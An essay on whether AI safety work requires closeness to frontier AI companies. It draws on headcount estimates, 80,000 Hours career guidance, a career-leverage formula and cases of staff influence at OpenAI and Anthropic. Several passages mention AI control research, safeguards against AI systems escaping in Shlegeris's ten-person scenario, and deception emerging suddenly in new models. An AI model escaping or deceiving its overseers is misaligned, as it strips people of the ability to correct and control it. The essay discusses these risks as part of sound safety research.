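# Who can contribute effectively to AI safety when only a few organisations control frontier development

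## Frontier AI companies and the people who work on AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. People in the field mostly have large harms in mind, such as a system pursuing goals its makers never intended, a criminal or a state using a capable model to develop a weapon, or humans losing control of systems that outperform them. Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that a definition built around catastrophe excludes racial discrimination and other harms that AI systems already cause, which are usually discussed as AI ethics. But the big AI companies use the narrow definition in their own safety policies, and most of the argument about who can contribute to AI safety assumes it.

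Technical research is the best-known part of the work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test that their research group, Epoch AI, ran on the model GLM 5.3. The model examined Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out from them where the holes were, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Researchers run such tests to learn what a model can do before someone with worse intentions finds out.

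AI safety work also includes policy, security and operations. In the summer of 2023 the AI company Anthropic wrote a "responsible scaling policy", which ties stronger safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models might reach. Its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced their own versions over the following year, apparently under Anthropic's influence, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them has stolen the model. A forty-person research institute also needs operations staff to run hiring rounds, negotiate contracts and make sure salaries arrive on time, or the research doesn't get done.

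### The companies at the frontier

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) clearly fit this definition. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November on the index that Epoch AI uses to compare models. It is less clear which other companies qualify. Epoch AI also counts Elon Musk's xAI among the leading laboratories. In summer 2024, 80,000 Hours put Meta in the top group and listed xAI and the French company Mistral as contenders. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The first signatory listed is the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a company that neither Epoch AI nor 80,000 Hours listed.

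Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train strong models, some months behind the leaders. They release many of these as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) and study or modify the model. GLM 5.3, the model in the Firefox test, is open-weight. Anthropic keeps the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 private, so customers can only send it questions and get answers back.

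Few companies reach this level, mainly because of the cost. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and committed to buying roughly $800 billion worth of computing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Within days, an amended filing put the commitments at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales. Growth may well shrink that number, but a university or a start-up with ordinary backing could not take on commitments of this size.

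Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers far exceeded supply by mid-2025, and Google DeepMind was reportedly holding some of its researchers to clauses that barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months.

A company can also use its newest model for its own research before customers or rivals see it. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as doing this, by using AI systems to help build better ones. If the plan works, the leading company may extend its lead.

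Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. These figures don't show how companies divide the American share. The amount of new capacity added each quarter also doubles about every nine months, so the capacity a newcomer would need to catch up grows quickly.

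### Where safety work happens

People who work on AI safety have roughly four kinds of employer: frontier companies, government bodies, independent non-profits and universities. What these people can see and decide varies a great deal.

Safety staff inside a frontier company may have stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure and more information than outsiders do, as 80,000 Hours points out. But executives, and ultimately whoever controls the board, decide whether to train or release a model. At Anthropic, two groups share that control, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters once the shares go on sale, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. Other employees will get shares that carry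 votes only on certain limited matters.

Government monitoring bodies test or oversee frontier models. They include Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Union's AI Office. Their staff can examine some models before release, though in the United States this depends largely on companies agreeing to it. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (May 2026) that Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI would give US officials early access to new models for national-security testing. President Trump then signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing regime, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Under a voluntary regime, officials can test models and issue warnings, but companies still decide whether to release them.

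Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are non-governmental organisations that assess AI companies' models or safety practices from outside. They see what a company agrees to show them. Anthropic plans to host embedded evaluators, who should soon be able to observe the company from inside. Many other non-profits don't need such access because they write policy proposals, campaign, or do field-building, which means recruiting, training, placing and funding people and organisations for AI safety work. Field-building often uses fellowships, months-long training programmes in which newcomers do safety or policy work under a mentor. All these organisations set their own agenda, within what their funders will pay for, but none has a formal say in what a company builds.

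Universities used to be at the centre of AI research. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) describe a decisive shift to private laboratories with privileged access to data, computing power and engineers. They say this leaves academics struggling to question or reproduce the behaviour of models whose internals they cannot inspect. A university group can use the public version of a company's model as any customer can, and it can study the internals of an open-weight model. Academics also keep considerable freedom, because tenure protects their choice of questions and their right to publish unwelcome answers.

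### How many people do it

Nobody has a good count of the people working on AI safety. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, reports the most detailed estimate, which dates from 2025 and puts the total at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work, across 68 active organisations, and about 500 in governance and policy. (A full-time equivalent is one person working full time, or two working half time.) A similar estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total.

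The 2025 count includes few company staff: 40 people at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. About 135 people work at government bodies, more than half of them at the UK AI Security Institute, and about 180 work at universities. Most of the rest, nearly 700, work at independent non-profits, along with some small safety start-ups.

These numbers are rough. The compiler estimated them largely from organisations' websites and listed one non-profit twice. A researcher at one university centre objected that the centre was listed with 10 people when the true number was closer to 18. The same researcher thought the list missed a number of Chinese groups and the many people who do safety work at places that don't advertise themselves as AI safety organisations. That last omission probably matters most, and it means the true figure is higher.

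A newer count, from Olson's (2026) March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only the companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Meanwhile, Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

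The later count gives OpenAI 200 safety staff, up from 25 in the earlier one. New hires can hardly explain the whole increase, so the two counts must define safety work differently, and Mentat complains that Olson doesn't define it. If Olson's company figure replaces the 2025 one, the total comes to about 1,400, which is probably low for late 2026 because the field had been growing by roughly a quarter each year. Even at double that size the field would be small, and on either count most of its people work outside the frontier companies.

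Published safety research has grown much faster than the headcount. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Growth accelerated between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. Over the whole period, the number of safety papers grew thirty-eightfold but their share grew thirteenfold, because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

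Silva and Oduro's definition excludes general work on making AI reliable, so a broader definition would give a larger number. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers fall under three topics: interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with deceptive models, methods for controlling them, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

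The number of papers suggests that the headcounts miss many researchers, especially at universities. 1,282 papers in one year is a lot for a field of 1,100 people, most of whom are not academics and nearly half of whom do no technical research. The comparison is rough, because one researcher may write several papers in a year, and a single paper may have a dozen authors, some of whom would not describe themselves as working on AI safety.

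Does someone who wants to make advanced AI safer have to work at one of the few frontier companies, or at an organisation allowed to examine their models? Or can outside research, law, public pressure and organisational skill change the outcome just as much?

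## The argument that influence requires closeness to the developers

A common answer is that people who want to make advanced AI safer should get as close to its developers as they can. Closeness can come from authority over decisions about frontier models, from access to the models and the computing power behind them, or from inside information about what a company plans to do. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, safety staff can have access to a new model but no say in its release.

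Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few companies decide how to build frontier models.
2. Only their staff, and the bodies that monitor them, can change those decisions.
3. Good safety research needs access that only these people have.
4. Work inside does more good than harm.
5. So career leverage rises with proximity, and field-building should send people there.

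Career leverage means how much difference one person's work makes to the outcome, compared with what would have happened without that person.

### Facts and values in the argument

The first three premises are empirical. The first is roughly true today, because so few companies can afford to train frontier models. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that fewer than ten people could slow AI development if they agreed to. That fits the premise, but Irving's list includes not only company chief executives but also the leaders of a couple of countries, who don't work for the companies.

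Premises 2 and 3 both contain the word "only", so a single counterexample would refute either one. A court ruling that forced a company to change a model would disprove the claim that only staff and monitors can change decisions. Outsiders have already disproved the claim about research. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd gave the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. Defenders of the argument can drop "only" and say instead that insiders are much more likely to change decisions, and that access makes their research better. Those claims are more plausible and harder to test.

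Premise 4 combines the factual question of how much a given job speeds up AI development, which nobody can measure well, with the moral question of whether someone may do harmful work to prevent a greater harm. In the June 2023 version of its guide to company jobs, 80,000 Hours said it was hugely uncertain about the ethics, partly because many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one.

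Todd thinks much of the disagreement about working at frontier companies comes from how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely, and see no hope in alignment research, tend to want an indefinite pause, which a job at one of these companies does little to bring about. Those who think nobody can stop the technology and humanity will probably get through tend to view these jobs much more favourably.

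The conclusion also contains the value judgement that people who recruit and fund newcomers should aim for the largest effect on AI, even if a newcomer has moral objections to working for the company. It also skips a step, because the premises are about how much insiders can do as a group, while career leverage is about how much one more person adds. An extra insider may add very little even if the group is essential.

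### Who has made the argument

A commenter on *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, who works at a software company, remembers picking up the argument from introductory reading in the 2010s, including work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and by 80,000 Hours. By 2021 the commenter believed that making a difference to AI safety required a job at an AI lab, reasoning that most of the change seemed to start in the labs, so they had to be the best place to steer it.

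80,000 Hours' guides to jobs at AI companies are more cautious than that. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours summed up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It kept those words when it revised the guide in August 2024, although the rest of the advice had changed quite a lot.

In 2023 the guide listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards as one of the main advantages of working there. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety, and did not recommend one over another. 80,000 Hours had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about catastrophe should be open to jobs that make models more capable. Eleven replied, and they disagreed with one another. It concluded that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many of these jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do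 some good.

80,000 Hours began revising its advice on working at the companies in May 2024, because events over the previous year had left it more concerned about them. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior safety staff had resigned. 80,000 Hours now wrote that "some" roles, rather than "many", had high potential to reduce risk. It removed the chance to shape a company's approach from its list of advantages, and advised that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. It also added a warning to its list of drawbacks that money and social pressure can make it harder to think objectively about risk.

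The revised guide also advises readers to avoid the vast majority of company jobs, including human resources and operations, unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. The earlier warning covered fewer jobs, mainly marketing, fundraising and work on training very large models more efficiently. The guide also says there are now many more promising ways to reduce risk from outside the companies than there used to be.

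Between 2023 and 2024, 80,000 Hours lost confidence that staff could change company decisions (premise 2) and became more worried about harm (premise 4). It still believed that access leads to better research (premise 3), and still counted some company safety jobs among the highest-impact jobs anywhere.

80,000 Hours narrowed its work to focus on advanced AI in 2025, a choice it described as a bet that might not pay off. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the organisation also stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs unrelated to transformative AI, but kept junior ones because newcomers can build skills in them. A stronger focus on AI does not necessarily mean a stronger focus on AI companies, since the career paths listed in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* in September 2026 include policy, security, hardware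 and field-building as well as technical research.

Asked on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2026 whether people should join the companies, Todd again said it was complicated. Todd called them some of the best places in the world for research on alignment and control. One reason is that an idea doesn't help much until someone works through all the details of putting it into a product, which company staff are well placed to do. But Todd also pointed out how convenient it is to conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. Todd thinks anyone who reaches that conclusion should question their motives and have a concrete plan that explains why the work has to happen inside a company. In another interview that month, with Qureshi (2026), Todd said many organisations were short of operations and communications staff, and that policy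 and government needed people too.

80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a 2026 web page, still singles out company staff, telling them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. The other two are former employees: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Their careers suggest that working at a company can be useful for what a person takes away from it. This is a weaker claim than premise 2, and it gives people a reason to leave at some point.

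Other people have acted on the argument, or against it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described leaving a major funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described leaving Anthropic for the independent evaluator METR. A month later, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed former students and other researchers inside the companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours grew out of, has become too close to the companies.

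### A formula for career leverage

A simple formula helps to show what these people disagree about:

leverage = a × v × c − h

Here *a* is the chance that a company or government uses the work, *v* is the value of the work if it is used, and *c* is the share of that value that would not have been produced otherwise. The harm done is *h*, in the same units as *v*. Nobody has measured these quantities for real jobs, and the units are arbitrary. The formula is meant to make people say which number they have in mind.

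Premise 2, that insiders can get their work adopted, is mostly a claim about *a*. Premise 3 is that access raises *v*, and premise 4 is that *h* is smaller than the rest. None of the premises is about *c*, which is lower for people who are more replaceable. A person is replaceable to the degree that someone else would have done the same work equally well.

Take some invented jobs, with invented numbers:

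| Invented job | a | v | c | h | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hire, easy to replace | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Non-profit hire | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Company hire, harder to replace | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The first company hire is five times as likely as the non-profit hire to see the work adopted. But the company had other good candidates, so 80% of the benefit would have happened anyway. That leaves 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.0, and subtracting the harm gives 0.7, slightly less than the non-profit hire's 0.8. If the company would have struggled to find someone as good, so that *c* is 0.5, the score rises to 2.2, well above the non-profit hire's.

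With these numbers, the two jobs tie when the company hire's *c* is 0.22. Probably no one can estimate *c* well enough to tell 0.20 from 0.22, so the ranking isn't a reliable guide to a choice like this one. Proximity still matters a great deal. If the harder-to-replace company hire had only a 0.1 chance of seeing the work adopted, the score would fall from 2.2 to 0.2. But ranking the jobs also requires some idea of who else would have taken the job.

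The formula omits career capital, which is the skills, connections and reputation that someone gains in a job and can use later. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought career capital was probably the biggest effect of working at a leading lab for someone early in their career.

Some critics of company jobs would also say that *v* = 10 is far too high. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than humans, so one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. It adds that a company might legally bar its researchers from taking important insights elsewhere, in which case the benefit could stay in one company. On this view, even an irreplaceable researcher whom the chief executive listens to would achieve little.

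### Would someone else have done it anyway?

80,000 Hours doesn't find replaceability a very convincing excuse for doing harmful work at AI companies. The excuse is that so many people apply to these companies that someone else would do the job anyway. But a company that offers someone a job has presumably judged that person better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, hiring them will lead to more harm. The companies also pay high salaries and hire fast, which suggests they are short of talented people. If so, an extra person adds to the total amount of work instead of just replacing someone else. 80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor, and it sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work even if the harm would happen regardless.

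Someone who makes the excuse wants the formula to multiply the harm by *c* as well as the benefit. For the easily replaced company hire, this reduces the harm from 0.3 to 0.06 and raises the score from 0.7 to 0.94, which is higher than the non-profit job's score. The choice of whether to multiply the harm by *c* can therefore decide which job looks better.

If only outcomes matter, the excuse has some logic, because someone who ignores benefits that would have happened anyway should ignore such harms too. 80,000 Hours does not dispute this in its first two replies. It argues, in effect, that *c* is higher than the excuse assumes, because the person hired is better than the runner-up and the company needs more people. But then *c* should be higher for good work too. If frontier companies are short of talent, that strengthens both the case against taking their harmful jobs and the case for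 taking their safety jobs. The moral reply would apply even if *c* were zero, and changing the estimates cannot rebut it.

The claim that replaceability is too hard to model is the weakest of the four. Leaving replaceability out of the calculation amounts to setting *c* to 1 for every job. The company hire would then score 4.7 and the non-profit hire 1.0, but this advantage for proximity comes entirely from ignoring replaceability. It seems better to try several values of *c* and see whether the ranking changes.

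A related excuse is that one person's contribution to a big industry is too small to matter. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by only 1/6,000. The adviser thought that the skills and position a safety-minded person gains from such work would probably outweigh this small effect. This claim is about the size of *h*, and it can be true even if nobody else would have taken the job. But a researcher at a frontier company may speed up development far more than an average conference author does, and 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

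The evidence is mixed on how replaceable the companies' safety staff are. The 2024 guide describes some of these roles as very hard to fill, because they take a lot of skill and sometimes many years of experience. High pay and fast hiring are weaker evidence, since they describe whole companies, including a great many sales staff. The 2023 guide warned that the jobs could be extremely competitive to get. Both guides can be right if hundreds of people apply and only a handful could do the work well. The value of *c* depends on how much better the person hired is than the runner-up, and on what the runner-up does next, which hardly anyone tracks. If the runner-up goes on to do good safety research at a university, the person who got the job has indirectly made that happen and deserves some credit for it.

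Irving thinks safety researchers at the companies tend to overestimate how much they would be missed. In the interview with Reed, Irving said that many of them should leave for governments, because the companies already have a lot of safety researchers and each additional one adds less. A researcher who is the only person pursuing a particular agenda may feel irreplaceable. Irving suggests that such people think of themselves more broadly, as safety researchers who could advise a government on many topics, while the company covers some of the work they leave behind. Irving's claim is only about the next few people to move, and Irving says it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left at once.

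The headcounts give some support to the view that an extra person would add more in government, because Olson's figure for company safety staff is more than twice the 2025 estimate for government bodies. Governments also pay less, which makes it harder for them to find a good second-choice candidate. But a company with more safety staff may also have more safety work to do, so headcounts alone can't show where an extra person would add most.

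The same reasoning can also favour taking a job inside an AI company. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, raised the idea, which he associates with Redwood Research, that a few people who care about safety could do a lot of good inside a company if they take important actions at critical moments. Todd says this is because the first few people get to make the easiest improvements. xAI has far fewer safety staff than OpenAI, so a capable person might be much harder to replace there. But Todd also says that most people can't stand working for a company whose mission they disagree with, and quit within a couple of years.

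Outside the companies, *c* is probably highest for people who start or lead organisations. If nobody else would have founded a research group, nearly everything it achieves depends on its founder. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, concludes that senior talent is scarce and that the field probably needs more leaders, though it warns that many of its sources are outdated or unreliable. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* says that promising field-building roles are hard to fill because so many qualified people prefer to do research or policy work themselves. Todd told Qureshi that METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two each quarter. At that rate the list would take roughly four to eight years, so a good extra hire would probably complete work that would otherwise have to wait.

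### Why short forecasts strengthen the argument

The argument for being close to the developers gets stronger if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that he plans around three scenarios. In the shortest, AI systems take over AI research within one to four years, and the companies then make perhaps five years' worth of progress in a year or less. In the middle one, this happens in the early 2030s, and further progress depends on building many more chips, which takes three to ten years. In the longest, progress stalls until someone finds a new approach or economic growth pays for much more computing power.

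Todd takes the short scenario seriously. He told Qureshi that forecasters he trusts gave it about a 10% chance of beginning in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028.

If they are right, outside work has less time to reach the people who build the models. A university researcher has to publish a result, someone at a company has to read and believe it, and an engineer has to build it into a product. Laws can take even longer. So *a* falls for most outside work, while a researcher inside the company can talk to the engineer directly. Access may matter more as well. Labenz pointed out that bad behaviour such as deception can appear quite suddenly from one generation of models to the next, and people with the newest model have the best chance of catching it early. Todd added that a company could start a rapid feedback loop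 in AI research and keep it secret for perhaps a couple of months. During those months, hardly anyone outside would know there was a decision to influence.

Short forecasts also make spending years building skills before trying to have an effect less attractive, but Todd doesn't think people should stop doing it. A year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost year of work in four or five years. He thinks everyone should plan at least five or ten years ahead, because there will still be useful work to do after very powerful AI arrives.

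But short forecasts also weaken the case for working at a developer in some ways. A graduate who joins a frontier company today may not have time to reach a position with any authority, whereas an experienced official already has one. Speeding up development also does more harm, since losing a month matters more when 24 remain than when 240 do.

Some people who expect very powerful AI soon have drawn the opposite conclusion from the argument's defenders. Irving expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take ten or twenty. He led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the British government, and in *Why I joined AISI* he gave as a reason that work on coordination was important and under-resourced. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years, but left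 Anthropic anyway, believing that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Both think the companies are unlikely to slow down or spend enough on safety without outside pressure, and that too few people are in a position to apply it.

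## How much safety staff can change inside a frontier company

Safety staff can change what their company does by doing the work themselves, by persuading managers, or by bargaining together. Their bargaining power depends on how scarce their skills are and how many colleagues join in, because a company can ignore a resignation threat from someone it can easily replace.

### Ten people in an indifferent company

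In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research considers what safety staff could do with hardly any support. Shlegeris imagines a rushed AI company where ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The company's leaders occasionally mention the risks of AI but don't take misalignment seriously. A more careful developer might aim for less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use. Shlegeris doubts that developers will hold themselves to such a standard under competitive pressure, and finds the ten-person scenario "scarily plausible".

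The ten employees can't stop a project or delay a release, but Shlegeris assumes that their company, like many start-ups, lets employees work on whatever they think needs doing. They could collect concrete evidence of danger to win over their colleagues, add safeguards that make it harder for an AI system to escape or do serious damage, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model that people can more safely rely on.

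The company would tolerate its safety staff as long as leaving them alone was easier than firing them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources and require very little from anyone else. If a measure makes another team's work harder, the company will drop it. Shlegeris therefore favours techniques that add complexity only to the safety team's own work, which can be as elaborate as the team likes. Within these limits, he thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from their company.

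Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power, a number that readers debated in the comments. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise it, reasoned that a company might have about 1,000 researchers, so ten people would get 1% if everyone had an equal share. They might get more because some requests would make sense for other reasons, such as monitoring how staff use AI inside the company. Another commenter, drawing on experience at Google, also started at 1% but went down to 0.3%, arguing that safety work needs less computing power than making models more capable, and that an indifferent company would value safety work less than its other research.

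The commenter who chose 0.3% also thought it was enough for useful safety work, so this disagreement may not matter much. Even 0.3% is a lot at the scale of 2026. It would be about $2.7 billion of the $895.4 billion of computing that Anthropic has committed to buy, though much of that computing may go to serving customers.

The same commenter's more serious objection was that almost anything useful disrupts colleagues' work. A large AI company's systems are complicated, and the engineers who maintain them work under many constraints. Even finding out how a system works means bothering busy people. A third commenter agreed, adding that engineers tend to get something barely working and then move on. Anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

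The commenters found some exceptions. A safety team could check records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disturb few people and might produce analysis that managers want anyway. It could also work on measures that improve the product, such as catching users' attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. These are worthwhile, but Shlegeris seems to have had a longer list in mind.

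Other commenters pointed out that the company could make even modest measures hard to carry out. It might keep its teams so separate that safety staff can't see the riskiest projects, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it sees them as troublemakers. If AI systems do most of the research, a small trusted group might run the most advanced project in secret. The ten might then have plenty of computing power but nothing important to use it on.

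### Who puts safety measures into products

After a safety technique works in an experiment, someone still has to build it into a product that millions of people use. At frontier companies this is a separate job from safety research, according to MATS Research, a field-building organisation that runs fellowships. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across the field. They said that researchers explore and test new ideas, while implementers turn those ideas into working parts of a production system.

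Safety improvements are difficult to implement because they can damage other aspects of a model. If a researcher finds a way to make a model produce fewer harmful answers, the implementer has to add it without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. That requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop, and detailed knowledge of the company's systems. Companies therefore tend to give these jobs to engineers they already employ.

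Outsiders can't practise this work because they have no production system to use. Tests on an open-weight model can't show how a technique would affect a company's unreleased model or the software around it. Some of the organisations interviewed suggested letting fellows work together on large codebases. That would teach them some of the engineering, but not how a particular company's systems behave.

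These findings support one part of the argument for proximity, since the people who put safety measures into products do work inside the companies. But the findings weaken the related advice to newcomers. Someone coming from a fellowship may not get a job at one of these companies. If they do, it will probably be in research, and they will depend on an experienced engineer, who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety, to put the research to use.

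MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and only some of its 23 interviewees work at frontier companies, so the interviews can't show how often companies hire outsiders for implementation. They are still consistent with the objection from the commenter with experience at Google, because a change that might harm a model's coding ability is also a problem for the team responsible for that ability.

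### Persuading managers

Safety staff have to persuade someone whenever they need a large budget or a different decision about a model. Few people have been better placed to do this than the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than humans. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on its board, and his co-leader, Jan Leike, was a longtime researcher there. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

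OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). Its computing power came through the ordinary budget, which the company reconsidered every quarter. One of these people said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. Quartz cited reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

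In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", as Fortune reported at the time. OpenAI later said it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the promise.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later. This may be why one commenter on Shlegeris's essay thought 3% of a frontier company's computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised Superalignment.

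The Superalignment case is strong evidence that a promise of resources is not enough. Sutskever and Leike had seniority, technical reputations and a public commitment from the company, and they still did not get the computing power they were promised. Few junior researchers could expect to do better by asking their managers. A clearer promise might have helped, if it had set a fixed amount for each year and someone outside the company had checked that it was delivered.

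Managers sometimes hold a model back. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 in September 2026 because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. But those faults also made it a bad product. Safety staff would have a much harder time stopping a model that worked well and customers wanted.

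### Bargaining together

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed that they could overturn a board decision. The board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 730 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Altman returned five days after the firing (Catacora, 2023, *Employee Power Play Puts Altman, Brockman Back At The Helm Of OpenAI*).

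The threat was believable because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) concluded that the prospect of losing so many people ended the attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever had led the push to fire Altman, but he changed sides and expressed deep regret.

The revolt is the clearest case of staff power at a frontier company, but it is awkward for people who hope that staff will make AI safer, because the employees defeated the people who were trying to hold the chief executive to account. Nobody knows whether AI would be safer now if the revolt had failed. It shows that staff can beat a board when most of them agree and have somewhere else to work. Safety staff are a small minority at these companies, so they would need many colleagues to agree with them.

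By autumn 2026, some safety-minded researchers seemed to have support inside frontier companies. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other leading companies. Companies need these researchers to build better models, and in 2025 the most sought-after received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When one of them resigned over safety in September, several remaining colleagues publicly endorsed the criticisms.

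The most concrete success concerned a political donation. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group. At the end of September, Brockman told staff that there were no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*.

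*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits employees with making Brockman back down over a donation. They probably deserve much of the credit, since Brockman gave his explanation to them. But the donation had also caused an intense public backlash, and the effects of the two pressures are hard to separate. The donation was also a personal gift, so Brockman could drop it without changing how OpenAI builds its models.

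OpenAI's position on state laws changed as well. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Axios they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the pace of the company's own technological progress "ultimately drives" its policy positions. Other people close to the companies pointed to safety incidents and growing public hostility to AI. Executives who now expect some regulation anyway have good reason to support bills they can help shape.

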